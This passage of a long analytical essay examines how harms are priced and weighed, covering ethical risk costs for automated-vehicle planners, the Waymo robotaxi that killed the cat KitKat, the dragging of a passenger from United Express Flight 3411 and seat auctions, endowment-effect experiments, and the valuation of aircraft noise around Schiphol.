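People favoured whichever side they imagined themselves on, and the observer's answers fell in between. In another experiment, participants who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 18 per cent of the time when the picture showed the passenger in the front seat and 45 per cent when it showed the passenger in the back, although the car was driving itself in both versions. Frank and colleagues suggest that people hold someone in the "driver's" seat more responsible.

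They treat the effect of perspective as a bias, which is reasonable when writing a general rule, because an observer has less reason to favour either side. But an average of observers' answers is a poor guide to how the people in the crash would respond. The participants who played pedestrians weren't in that position either, since no car had come near them. All these studies record onlookers' verdicts about rare, deadly choices. A cyclist is far more likely to meet a car that passes too close and hurts nobody, and the surveys provide little evidence about how people respond to that.

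### Planners that distribute risk

Ordinary driving constantly distributes risk. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) proposed a planner that would share out such risks fairly by following a set of ethical principles. Kirchmair and Paulo replied in the same journal that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could conflict. Principles of this general kind might conflict if, for example, one plan gives a cyclist 9 units of risk and a driver 1, while another gives each of them 6. The first plan has the lower total and the second is more equal, so a planner designed to keep total risk low and share it equally has to rank those goals or weigh them against each other.

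Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, raise a different objection. Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the automated car's own perspective, but the same encounter can look very different to the other party. In their example, a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The manoeuvre may be quite safe given what the overtaking car's sensors show, but still alarm people who did not know the car was there.

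They define risk as the expected severity of a collision. It depends on how uncertain each party is about the other's movements and on how badly a collision would hurt each of them. The car therefore calculates two risks for every other road user, and its designer chooses one of three ways to turn them into a cost:

$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma(t)\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{i\to\text{car}}(t)$$

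$$J_{\text{alt}} = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma(t)\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{\text{car}\to i}(t)$$

$$J_{\text{coll}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}}+J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

These are the egoistic, altruistic and collective risk costs, in that order. The sums run over the $N$ other road users, numbered $i$, and over the time steps $t$ from the present ($t=0$) to the end of the car's planning period ($t=T$). $R_{i\to\text{car}}(t)$ is the predicted risk that road user $i$ poses to the car at step $t$, and $R_{\text{car}\to i}(t)$ is the predicted risk that the car poses to road user $i$. The weight $w_R$ sets how much risk counts relative to other goals, such as keeping to the planned speed. The function $\gamma$ is supposed to make later risks count for less, but the printed formula grows with time, probably because a minus sign is missing.

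Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three costs in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in which lanes merge, and 65 based on recordings of a US highway. In one T-junction scene, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let it pass. Over all the scenarios, the collective car's own risk cost was 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher than the egoistic car's, and the risk cost for each other road user was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. The collective car still travelled almost as far, and at the T-junctions both cars covered about 52 metres on average. The altruistic car did worst overall because it greatly increased its own risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective car did.

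Some fall in the others' risk cost was to be expected, since the collective car was minimising a formula that includes it. The more interesting result is that the car had to accept little extra risk. It is unclear whether this would hold on a real road, because the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and never braked or swerved in response to the car.

### A cyclist and an oncoming van

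An invented example shows how the choice of cost changes the way the car drives. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist while a van approaches in the other lane. The car can pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and come nearer to the van. For simplicity, the example has a single time step, $w_R$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and both ways of passing are equally quick.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
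|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car from the cyclist | 1 | 0 |
| Risk to the car from the van | 2 | 4 |
| **Egoistic cost** | **1.5** | **2** |
| Risk to the cyclist from the car | 12 | 4 |
| Risk to the van from the car | 2 | 4 |
| **Altruistic cost** | **7** | **4** |
| **Collective cost** | **4.25** | **3** |

The egoistic car passes close and the other two pass wide. Now suppose an engineer, without learning anything about the cyclist, decides that cyclists can predict the car's path fairly well, and that this cuts the risk from the cyclist's perspective to a quarter. That risk falls from 12 to 3 for the close pass and from 4 to 1 for the wide one. The collective cost is now 2 for the close pass and 2.25 for the wide one, so the collective car passes close as well.

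Tolksdorf and colleagues had to make assumptions of this kind because, as they note, models of how other people predict an automated car's movements are still at an early stage. They set the other road users' uncertainty by hand instead of measuring it. A prediction program supplied a spread of possible paths for the automated car, and they multiplied that spread by a factor below 1 for low uncertainty, 1 for moderate and above 1 for high. Everyone in a scene got the same factor, so the simulations never included a scene where one driver had seen the car and another had it in a blind spot, although that is the sort of case that motivates the approach.

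The factor does affect how the car drives. In one merging scene, the collective car sped up and took a narrow gap when the others' uncertainty was low, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when it was moderate or high. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this desirable, and it is if the factor is set correctly. If a company sets it too low, its cars will squeeze in front of people who don't know what the cars are about to do.

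The planner also assumes that other people expect, on average, the path the car has actually planned, and that only the spread around that path varies. But some frightened people confidently expect something else. A cyclist may be sure that a car will give way, then see it turn across the cycle lane. Widening the spread captures this mistaken expectation only crudely.

Automated cars may be unusually hard to predict. Fortune (2023) quoted a man who found it disconcerting to share a street with a car with nobody inside, because "you can't make eye contact with it". A more recent case parallels the planner's two perspectives. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a robotaxi stopped within 13 feet (about 4 metres) of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Her father said it had nearly run her over. Waymo, the operator,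 said it would not have hit her. Waymo may be right about the braking distance, but the father couldn't have known that at the time.

A planner with a collective cost could account for such a parent by keeping a larger distance. It would pass the use test because the assumed uncertainty changes how the car drives. It has not yet passed the tracking test because nobody has compared the assumed values with what cyclists, drivers or parents expected. A study could do this with the method He and colleagues used for passengers, by showing people scenes from the cyclist's position and asking where they think the car will go next.

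The formulas also have a more technical problem. Both basic costs divide by $N$, so they average risk over everyone in the scene. If eighteen distant cars that neither pose nor face any risk joined the cyclist and the van, the cyclist's contribution would shrink to a tenth of its previous size, while the cost of being late would stay the same. A car would then have less reason to slow down for the cyclist in heavy traffic, and that would be hard to justify to the cyclist.

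### Claims of different strength

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) start from individuals instead. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. The more severely a collision would injure someone, the stronger their claim, so a pedestrian often has a stronger claim than a passenger, whom the car protects. Under the theory, claims cannot be added up, so many slight injuries cannot outweigh one grave injury.

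The measure of harm to road user $k$ is

$$h_k = c_k \,\lVert \mathbf{v}_f - \mathbf{v}_k \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the person's velocity just before the collision, $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the velocity just after it and $c_k$ is higher for people whom the collision is more likely to injure severely. A sudden large change of velocity therefore means a lot of harm.

Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to favour that person. Evans and colleagues give an example ranking, informed by the Moral Machine, with young pedestrians at the top and adult car passengers at the bottom. Finally, the designer picks a "moral profile", a rule for combining claims and valences. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects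 its passengers unless doing so would put someone of higher valence at severe risk.

They work through a case in which the car can hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option puts the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car stops protecting the pedestrian and minimises its passengers' harm. The egoistic car minimises the pedestrian's harm instead, because hitting the pedestrian would also cause severe harm. At the lower speed, neither hitting the wall nor hitting the pedestrian crosses the threshold for severe injury, so the egoistic car hits a young person to spare its passengers the collision with the wall. Many people would find that outrageous,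 and an engineer who chose a profile by its name might not expect it.

This theory gets closer than an average of risks to what people outside the car are owed, because it is based on the objections each of them could make. The valences partly undo this, because a claim is supposed to rest on a reason that belongs to the person who makes it, whereas a valence depends on how much other people want to save that person. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude most candidates for a valence, perhaps leaving only categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

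The theory also applies only in dilemmas, when every available action would harm someone or break a traffic rule. The rest of the time, the car plans for efficiency and performance. A cyclist might be furious about a close pass, but the car's decision would not have taken that objection into account, because the car had a lawful way past that hit nobody.

### The death of KitKat

At about 11.40 pm on Monday 27 October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi ran over and killed a cat outside Randa's Market, a liquor store in San Francisco's Mission District. The nine-year-old cat, KitKat, lived in the shop and was known as the "Mayor of 16th Street". Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, reported that friends raised a glass to KitKat in the bar next door the following day. One of them said he had taught the cat two commands in Ukrainian. Neighbours built a memorial of candles, flowers and photographs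 around a tree, which nearly doubled in size by that Thursday.

Waymo confirmed that its car had killed the cat. According to ABC7 News' *SF Mission neighbors mourn bodega cat allegedly killed by Waymo* (2025), the company said the robotaxi had stopped to pick up passengers and KitKat darted under it as it pulled away. Video of the death came out in December. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a car that failed to detect the cat underneath it and drove off. If the summary is right, people have much more reason to blame the company, though they miss the cat just as much either way.

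The anger soon reached local politics. KQED (2025), a public broadcaster, reported that Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the city's Board of Supervisors, called on the state to let counties vote on whether robotaxis may operate. She accused Waymo of treating "human beings and our animals as data points". A neighbour who had helped with the memorial said she would "absolutely not" vote to allow the cars. *Beloved SF cat's death fuels Waymo criticism* (Ha, 2025) reports that some signs in the area criticised Waymo, while others pointed out how many deaths human drivers cause.

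By the measures in this section, the incident caused almost no harm. Evans and colleagues define harm as something that humans suffer in a collision, and explicitly exclude the "affective value" of things such as trees and monuments. A planner like that of Tolksdorf and colleagues counts only the road users that the car has detected, so it leaves out a cat that the sensors miss.

An engineer could add a term for animals. Suppose that there is one chance in a thousand that an animal has crept under a robotaxi while it stood at the kerb, and that a reliable check takes five seconds. If the cost function treats an animal's death as equivalent to $w$ minutes of delay, the check is worthwhile when

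$$0.001\,w > \frac{5}{60}$$

which means when $w$ is more than about 83 minutes. Many people would accept that price for a cat. But this term would stand for the animal's death and would be the same for a stray that nobody knew. It would represent the neighbours' grief only if somebody had used that grief to choose $w$.

The psychological harm term in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) is a closer candidate. The paper defines psychological harm as mental or emotional trauma "to victims or close others", which could cover the people who looked after KitKat. The researchers asked 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, to choose between pairs of outcomes that differed in psychological harm and five other factors, such as physical harm and legality. They then used a statistical model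 to estimate how much each factor affected the choices.

In scenarios with little or no physical injury, severe trauma had the largest weight, at −1.99. This means that severe trauma multiplies the odds of choosing an option by $e^{-1.99}$, or about 0.14, compared with the lowest level of distress. If two options differed only in this way, people would pick the one with severe trauma only about 12 per cent of the time, according to the model. Low and moderate distress had no statistically significant effect.

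This is good evidence that people, or at least Dutch students, think a car should take serious emotional harm into account. However, the model predicted only 64 per cent of choices correctly, and it gives a weight for emotional harm but no way to measure that harm. Participants read the words "severe trauma" on a screen, but a car pulling away from a kerb would have to predict the trauma. To do that for KitKat, it would have needed to identify the cat and estimate how many people loved it.

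Even if a car could do this, perhaps it shouldn't. A planner that minimised expected grief would take more care around a famous cat than a stray, and around a popular person than someone with no friends. This is the same problem as with valences, because how much protection someone gets would depend on other people's feelings. Strong public grief is a good reason for a company to reconsider how it treats all animals, but not to treat one animal better than another.

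The anger is even harder to turn into a term, because much of it was not about any choice the car could have made that night. Fielder argued that a human driver "can hop out, say sorry" and that the police can track one down after a hit-and-run. She also objected that politicians in Sacramento had decided the future of these cars behind closed doors. Waiting five more seconds at the kerb would have saved the cat, but the neighbourhood would still have had no vote on the cars. Mike Zeidan, who owns Randa's and took care of KitKat, asked instead for more sensors under the cars, pointing out that it could have been a child.

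Waymo sent its "deepest sympathies" to the owner and the community and promised to donate to a local animal rights organisation, though Mission Local (2025) reported that the company did not say how much or to which one. Waymo declined to comment on Fielder's resolution.

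## The bumped passenger on United Express Flight 3411

Waymo could not ask residents of the Mission District in advance how much KitKat meant to them. An airline that needs a seat back has an easier job, because the people who might lose theirs are on the plane and can name a price. On 9 April 2017, United Airlines asked passengers several times for volunteers, but security officers still ended up dragging a 69-year-old doctor down the aisle.

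*United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411* (Klint, 2017) reproduces the airline's account. United Express Flight 3411, from Chicago to Louisville, had 70 seats and was overbooked by one passenger. Nobody volunteered to wait, so United turned away someone who had no seat assignment yet, paid that person and let the others board. Meanwhile, an earlier flight to Louisville had a maintenance problem. Four crew members booked on it had to work a flight from Louisville to Newark early the next morning, and United expected their absence to disrupt the plans of more than 100 customers. It therefore put the four on Flight 3411, which was already full.

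Agents offered an $800 travel credit, meals and a hotel room to anyone who would leave. According to Travel Weekly, they needed a supervisor's permission to go above $500. Nobody accepted, so United used its procedure for choosing people to remove. The first two people it selected, a couple, got off. The next two were David Dao and his wife. Dao refused, saying that he had patients to see the next day. One passenger then offered to leave for $1,000, but United needed two volunteers to keep both Daos on board. Nobody else would go without a guarantee of reaching Louisville that night, which United couldn't give. Officers from the Chicago Department of Aviation pulled Dao out of his seat. His lawyer said that he had lost two front teeth, broken his nose and suffered a concussion (Toh, 2017, *Read United Airlines CEO's Full Response to Lawmakers*).

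The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) found that United had broken the rules on overbooking by initially paying one bumped passenger the wrong amount and by not giving the Daos written notice of their rights, but it took no enforcement action. Witnesses disagreed about whether United had offered to let one of the Daos stay once the volunteer came forward, and the Department could not resolve the conflict.

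### What the ranking contained

Federal News Network's *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping* summarises the procedure. Software applied it, and gate agents did not decide who stayed.

- Passengers without a seat assignment lose out first.
- Next come the passengers who paid the least.
- Check-in time decides the order among people who paid the same fare.
- Passengers with status in United's loyalty programme are safe unless everyone on the plane has status, in which case those with the lowest status go first.
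- Unaccompanied minors and passengers with disabilities are exempt.

Toh reports that fare class and domestic itineraries were the deciding factors in selecting the four people on board Flight 3411. The ranking did not include passengers' reasons for travelling, so it could not account for Dao's patients. It also did not include whether a person was already seated or still at the gate, or how the other passengers would react. Agents had just been asking what passengers would accept to leave, but the ranking did not include that either.

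The Department of Transportation found the criteria non-discriminatory and saw no evidence that United had selected anyone because of race or national origin. A lawful ranking can still be a poor guide to who will suffer most. A low fare may show that someone booked early or doesn't have much money, but it is weak evidence that they don't mind waiting until the next day.

The last exemption is different because it protects people for a reason that no fare or loyalty status can outweigh. United's software could therefore already treat some claims as constraints, but these included none that Dao could make.

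### How a seat auction works

In 1968 the economist Julian Simon published a two-page proposal for avoiding such confrontations. Conversable Economist's *Julian Simon's "Almost Practical Solution to Airline Overbooking"* (2017) quotes it at length. Simon began with the passenger's "fit of impotent rage" at holding a valid ticket for a plane with no room. He proposed giving every ticket holder an envelope and a form on which to write the lowest sum they would accept for waiting for the next flight. The lowest bidder would get that sum in cash, and everyone else would fly.

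Airlines had previously relied on their staff's guesses. FEE's *Delta Paid Passengers $10,000 to Give Up Their Flight Seats* (2022) quotes a 1974–75 handbook in which American Airlines told employees to remove the most recent ticket buyer if "good judgment" suggested that this person would be less inconvenienced than someone else. Simon's form replaces the guess with the passenger's own answer. Regulators adopted a version of the idea in 1978, and airlines now have to look for volunteers before they bump anyone. Delta went further by asking passengers at check-in how much they would take to give up their seats and bumping those who asked for the least, according to Los Angeles Times' *United says it'll pay bumped passengers up to $10,000* (2017).

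Simon's version gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who would leave for $400 might write $600 and hope that this is still low enough. An airline can remove the incentive by paying everyone who leaves the same price, set by other people's bids. If it needs four seats, let $p$ be the fourth-lowest price that the other passengers ask. A passenger whose true minimum is $v$ and who writes down $b$ then gains

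$$u = \begin{cases} p - v & \text{if } b < p \\ 0 & \text{if } b > p \end{cases}$$

The passenger's best answer is $b = v$, their willingness to accept. A higher $b$ can't raise $p$ and may lose them a payment they would have accepted, while a lower $b$ risks their having to leave for less than $v$.

The eight passengers below are invented, and all have answered truthfully. The airline needs four seats. The last column shows the most each passenger would pay if the airline instead charged them to keep their seats.

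| Passenger | Fare paid | Asking price | Would pay to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250 | $400 | $150 |
| B | $180 | $600 | $250 |
| C | $310 | $750 | $100 |
| D | $220 | $1,000 | $300 |
| E | $120 | $1,300 | $200 |
| F | $140 | $1,800 | $350 |
| G | $340 | $3,000 | $120 |
| H | $110 | $9,000 | $180 |

Without a cap, A, B, C and D leave. Paying each of them their own asking price costs $2,750, and paying all four the next-lowest asking price, $1,300, costs $5,200. If the airline caps its offers at $800, A, B and C still leave, but D does not, and the airline is one seat short. If it then chooses by lowest fare, it removes H, who has the cheapest ticket and minds leaving most, when another $200 would have persuaded D to leave.

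The airline may have a financial reason not to pay the extra $200. *United Unveiled Its Response to the Passenger Dragging Incident* (2017), from the travel blog View from the Wing, explains that the law required airlines to pay passengers bumped involuntarily four times their one-way fare, up to $1,350. H's fare was $110, so removing H costs $440, while D costs $1,000. A program that minimised payments would choose H. The blog makes the same point about Flight 3411, where United had no reason to offer volunteers more than the most it would owe a passenger it forced off.

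In a law review note written when the limit was $400, Elliott Blanchard argued that uniform compensation formulas like this one had made sense while the government regulated the airline industry, but that passengers had since become too varied for them. H is an extreme example of that variety.

The auction does well on three of the tests. An asking price comes from the affected person, so it should roughly track how much that person minds, and it directly changes who leaves. A passenger can also correct an error by refusing a price that is too low. But the form has room only for a number, so it doesn't show whether H is a surgeon, is going to a funeral, or just dislikes United.

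It also treats each passenger separately, but the Daos were travelling together. The $1,000 volunteer could have saved one seat, which may be worth little to a couple who won't split up. An auction could let couples submit a joint price. It could also ask for separate prices for arriving tonight and arriving tomorrow, because that difference mattered to the other passengers on Flight 3411.

### Coffee mugs and aeroplane seats

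The figures in the last column of the table are much lower than those in the column before it, although both columns concern the same seat. Economists long assumed that the most a person would pay for something should nearly equal the least they would accept to give it up, unless the sum is large enough to make them noticeably richer or poorer. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested this assumption with coffee mugs.

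In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University started by trading tokens that the experimenters would exchange for stated amounts of cash. Trade went as theory predicted. Then every second student received a mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore. The students with mugs marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. Because the experimenters had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half should have changed hands. Only about a fifth of the expected trades took place, and the median selling price was more than twice the median buying price. Three more rounds with the mugs made no difference.

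The token trades suggest that the students had neither misunderstood the rules nor haggled out of habit, since either should have led them to trade too few tokens as well. In a later experiment, Kahneman and colleagues drew the price at random, so that nobody could gain by misstating a value. The median values were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

Buyers had to spend their own money, which could have held their prices down. A further experiment, with 77 students, therefore added a group of "choosers", who decided at each price whether to take a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers were in the same financial position, since both would go home with a mug or the cash, but the sellers already had their mugs. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap therefore came from reluctance to give up a mug, and very little from reluctance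 to spend money.

Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Later research supports the gap more firmly than this explanation. Tunçel and Hammitt's 2014 meta-analysis found that willingness to accept averaged about three times willingness to pay, with larger ratios for things people don't normally buy, such as environmental goods. But in 2005 Plott and Zeiler reported that the gap for mugs disappeared when they trained participants thoroughly, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. They concluded that misunderstandings of the procedure had caused it. Passengers at an airport don't get these conditions, so an airline should expect a gap whichever explanation is right.

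Kahneman and colleagues also note that people who demand enormous sums for the loss of a public good, such as clean air, may do so partly because they consider the transaction illegitimate, which would make their figure partly a protest. This explanation matters more for Dao. H's $9,000 could be an accurate measure of a terrible inconvenience, an opening bid, or a protest that the airline shouldn't be asking at all. An auction leaves H alone in all three cases. But an analyst who later averaged the eight asking prices to estimate the value of a seat would be treating any protest among them as a measurement.

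The choice between the two measures also changes who has to leave. The table applies three rules to the same eight passengers.

| Rule for choosing four people | Who leaves | Total of their asking prices |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest asking price | A, B, C, D | $2,750 |
| Lowest fare | B, E, F, H | $12,700 |
| Lowest willingness to pay | A, C, G, H | $13,150 |

The rule based on willingness to pay does worst here because G and H badly need to get home but have little money to spare. Real passengers might differ less. But better data can't tell an airline whether to use willingness to pay or willingness to accept, because that depends, as with the gentler taxi ride, on who has to buy from whom. Willingness to accept is the right measure if the seat belongs to the passenger, and willingness to pay is right if it belongs to the airline until the plane takes off. *Economic calculation and transaction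 costs*, an economics paper about the auction system, likewise treats overbooking as a problem of property rights in seats.

Passengers on Flight 3411 had already sat down. If the endowment effect seen in the mug experiments also applies to airline seats, they would have wanted more money to give up their seats than they would have at the gate, where their position was closer to that of the choosers. Nobody has tested this on these passengers, but the possibility is a good reason to hold the auction before boarding.

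### What people expect of a seller

Simon predicted that airlines would reject his scheme because an auction would seem "embarrassing" and "crass". Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found some support for his worry in telephone surveys of Canadians, published in 1986 as *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. In one question, a hardware shop raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82 per cent of respondents called this unfair. In another, a shop found one last popular doll before Christmas and auctioned it to the highest bidder, and 74 per cent objected.

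They accepted some price rises. For example, 79 per cent thought it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a 30-cent rise in the cost of a head of lettuce. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people feel entitled to the usual terms of a transaction and also think a firm is entitled to its usual profit. By these standards, a firm may pass on a loss but may not use a shortage to charge customers more.

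Simon's auction differs from the auction of the doll because the airline pays and nobody has to take part, so the surveys give little reason to expect outrage at an offer of money for a seat. Removing someone by force is harder to defend by these standards. United was trying to avoid a loss, as the grocer was, and passengers might well have accepted a request for help. But United dealt with its shortage by taking back a seat it had already given to a passenger. View from the Wing notes that the airline's contract, which almost nobody reads, allows bumping, while customers believe they have bought a particular seat on a particular flight. International Business Times' *United Airlines Promised Federal Regulators That All Ticketed Passengers Are Guaranteed Seats* suggests they had some basis for this belief.

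### A price that was too low, or a refusal

Oscar Munoz, United's chief executive, said in *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee* (2017) that the airline had not offered enough money or good enough alternative flights. He announced that it would now pay volunteers up to $10,000 and ask people at check-in whether they would give up a seat for money. This fits the view that the whole episode was a failed purchase. United's 2016 record fits it too, since most people who gave up a seat accepted the airline's offer. Toh reports that United involuntarily bumped 3,765 of its 86.8 million mainline passengers that year, or fewer than one in 23,000, and found 16 volunteers for every person it forced to wait.

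A higher offer would probably have freed the four seats on Flight 3411, though it might have had to be much higher. Klint's summary of United's letter to the Senate puts the offer at $1,000 instead of $800, which would mean that even $1,000 attracted only one person. The others wanted to arrive that night. The earlier flight eventually left, several hours late, with one of the bumped passengers aboard, so United could have offered people a chance, though not a guarantee, of getting home that evening.

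Bumping became much rarer afterwards. According to the Department of Transportation, US airlines involuntarily bumped 0.62 of every 10,000 passengers in 2016, 0.34 in 2017 and 0.14 in 2018. Better offers may have contributed, but they can't explain the whole decline. United also cut overbooking on small planes and on the last flight of the day, and began requiring crew to book at least an hour before departure.

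The other view is that Dao was claiming a right to his seat, not bargaining over it. He had a ticket and a seat, and he explained that his patients expected him in the morning. In a television interview, Munoz said that Dao could not have been at fault, because he was a paying passenger sitting in his seat on the plane. Two of United's reforms fit this view better than the $10,000 does, because United can't avoid them by paying more. It stopped calling the police to remove customers and stopped making seated passengers give up their seats, except for safety or security.

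Nobody offered Dao $10,000, so we don't know whether he would have left for that amount. Even if he would have, that wouldn't have entitled United to the seat for $800. Similarly, a homeowner's willingness to sell doesn't give a buyer the right to move in at a price the owner has turned down. The general argument about claims and sums comes up again with the lorry driver. What a court might award for Dao's injuries is a matter of damages.

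The two views conflict less than they seem to. United needed four passengers who would give up their seats for enough money, and Dao didn't have to be one of them. In an auction without a cap, United would have kept raising its offer to find those four while he stayed in his seat. This kind of auction lets a passenger refuse without anyone having to understand why. Because United capped its offer, it went from asking for volunteers to ordering passengers off the plane.

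It would still miss some things that matter, because people who need money tend to ask for less. A nurse with an early shift and overdue rent may leave for $700 while a wealthy golfer holds out for $5,000. Scanlon's point about urgency applies here, since the golfer's stronger preference isn't a stronger claim. This is a smaller wrong than the one done to Dao because the nurse agreed to leave, but it is still a reason for airlines to keep exemptions that don't depend on price.

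An auction also leaves out the people who watch, so asking prices collected at the gate could not have predicted the public's reaction. Most of the anger came from people who hadn't lost a seat. One video had 6.8 million views in less than a day. United had bumped thousands of people the year before without a similar reaction, so the loss of a seat can't explain the anger. People were angry about the force, who had used it, and on whose behalf. Some blamed the supervisor, others the officers or the company.

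Measuring the anger in money afterwards didn't work well either. In a poll of 1,900 people three days later, 44 per cent of prospective fliers who had heard of the incident said they would avoid United even if another airline cost $66 more and took three hours longer. Yet United's profit for that quarter was 39 per cent higher than a year earlier. One economist attributed this to the small number of large US airlines, which left many customers with little choice. If so, the financial results reflected the lack of alternatives, and a company that used them to judge customers' anger would have greatly underestimated it.

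Congress responded in 2018 by prohibiting airlines from removing a passenger to free a seat once the passenger has checked in on time and the gate agent has accepted their boarding pass. Airlines can still remove passengers for other reasons, such as safety. An airline in United's position now has to keep raising its offer or find its crew another way to Louisville.

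## Residents under a flight path

An airline can find out what a seat on an overbooked flight is worth by raising its offer until a passenger gives one up. Quiet can't be priced this way, because a family that refuses to sell will still hear the planes that fly over its neighbours. A government that approves a runway, or a program that chooses flight paths, still needs some idea of how much the noise matters. Economists have three main ways to put a price on it, and the results can differ greatly because each method measures something different.

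### Three ways to price noise

The most direct method is to ask residents what they would pay for less noise, or how much compensation they would accept for more. As with airline seats, the second figure tends to be much higher. Van Praag and Baarsma (2005), in *Using happiness surveys to value intangibles*, valued noise around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Their 2004 discussion-paper version reviews earlier attempts elsewhere, including one in which Feitelson and colleagues asked people near an Israeli airport what they would pay for the same house at different noise levels. Home owners' answers fell by 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of the price for each extra unit of noise. These figures may be high because some people wouldn't buy a house above a certain noise level at any price. Residents also have a reason to exaggerate if they think their answers will affect compensation. Van Praag and Baarsma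 expected exaggeration or even a boycott around Schiphol, where noise was a heated political issue.

The house-price method compares similar homes in noisy and quiet places. On average, prices fall by about 0.6 per cent for each extra unit of noise, so a $200,000 house would sell for $176,000 in a place with 20 more units. But estimates vary widely. Two studies of Heathrow gave 0.25 and 3.57 per cent. The method assumes that buyers know about the noise and its effects on health, and that people move when a house no longer suits them. The lower price gives some compensation to someone who buys a house that is already noisy, but an owner who was there before the runway has to live with the noise and also loses money on the house.

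In the third method, wellbeing valuation, researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, rather than asking them to put a price on anything. They then estimate how the answers vary with noise and with income, and calculate how much extra income would offset the noise.

### The Schiphol study

In 1998, van Praag and Baarsma posted a long questionnaire on health, wellbeing and living conditions to a random sample of households within 50 kilometres of Schiphol. It listed aircraft as one of nine possible sources of noise, so that the airport would not stand out. Only 17 per cent of households replied, but the 1,400 respondents resembled the local population on the characteristics the researchers could check. Aircraft noise bothered 32 per cent of them often or always, compared with 13.5 per cent for road traffic.

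Respondents also placed their lives on a ladder from 1, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Nearly two-thirds chose 7 or 8. The researchers used postcodes to look up the official noise level at each address in Kosten units, a Dutch measure that combines the loudness and number of flights and adjusts for the time of day.

Their statistical model treats the chosen step as a rough reading of an underlying level of satisfaction, $W$. In simplified form, it consists of two equations:

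$$W = 0.710 \ln y - 0.1126\,N + \dots$$

$$N = 0.3445 \ln K + \dots$$

Here $y$ is the household's net monthly income, $N$ is how much aircraft noise the person perceives, and $K$ is the official noise level. The dots stand for other influences, such as age and family size in the first equation, and having a garden or being at home during the day in the second. The figure 0.710 applies to a household of average size, and 0.1126 applies to a home without noise insulation. Because of the logarithms, a rise from 20 to 30 Kosten units has the same effect as a rise from 30 to 45.

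Suppose noise rises from 20 to 30 units over an uninsulated home with an income of €1,500 a month.

1. The logarithm of the noise level rises by $\ln(30/20) = 0.405$, so perceived noise rises by $0.3445 \times 0.405 = 0.140$.
2. Satisfaction falls by $0.1126 \times 0.140 = 0.0157$.
3. To restore it, the logarithm of income has to rise by $0.0157 / 0.710 = 0.022$, which means about 2.2 per cent more income, or €34 a month.

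With insulation, the sum is about €12. Van Praag and Baarsma calculated that compensating every household for aircraft noise above 20 units would cost about €100 million a year, or €2.73 per passenger.

If cheaper housing had already made up for the noise, people with the same income would have been equally satisfied in noisy and quiet places. In the model, they weren't. Van Praag and Baarsma also found no significant relation between the official noise level and housing costs, and concluded that prices in the area hardly reflected noise. They had good reason to doubt that the housing market was working, since about 70 per cent of homes in the Amsterdam area were social housing, the wait for one was about eight and a half years in 2002, and the state controlled rents. But their "housing costs" were rents and mortgage payments, which depended mainly on how long ago people had moved in. These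 findings are decent evidence that cheap housing wasn't compensating residents, but they don't show that someone buying a noisy house in 1998 would have paid as much as for a similar quiet one.

The noise estimate also has a weakness. The official noise level had no statistically significant effect on life satisfaction. An effect appeared only when the researchers used perceived noise, which they calculated partly from each person's own answer about aircraft. Someone in low spirits may answer more negatively about both aircraft and life satisfaction, which would make noise look more harmful than it is. The two results are compatible, though, because the two-step model implies an effect of −0.039 ($0.3445 \times -0.1126$), which is well within the margin of error of the direct estimate of −0.024. The data are consistent with either a modest effect of noise or none.

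Under the formula, a household with €4,500 a month would receive three times as much as one with €1,500 for the same noise, because each extra euro adds less to its satisfaction. That makes sense as a measure of the money needed to offset each household's loss of satisfaction. But it is hard to accept as a measure of what an airport owes them, and van Praag and Baarsma describe it as politically hard, though not impossible, to defend.

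### Disputed prices in Britain

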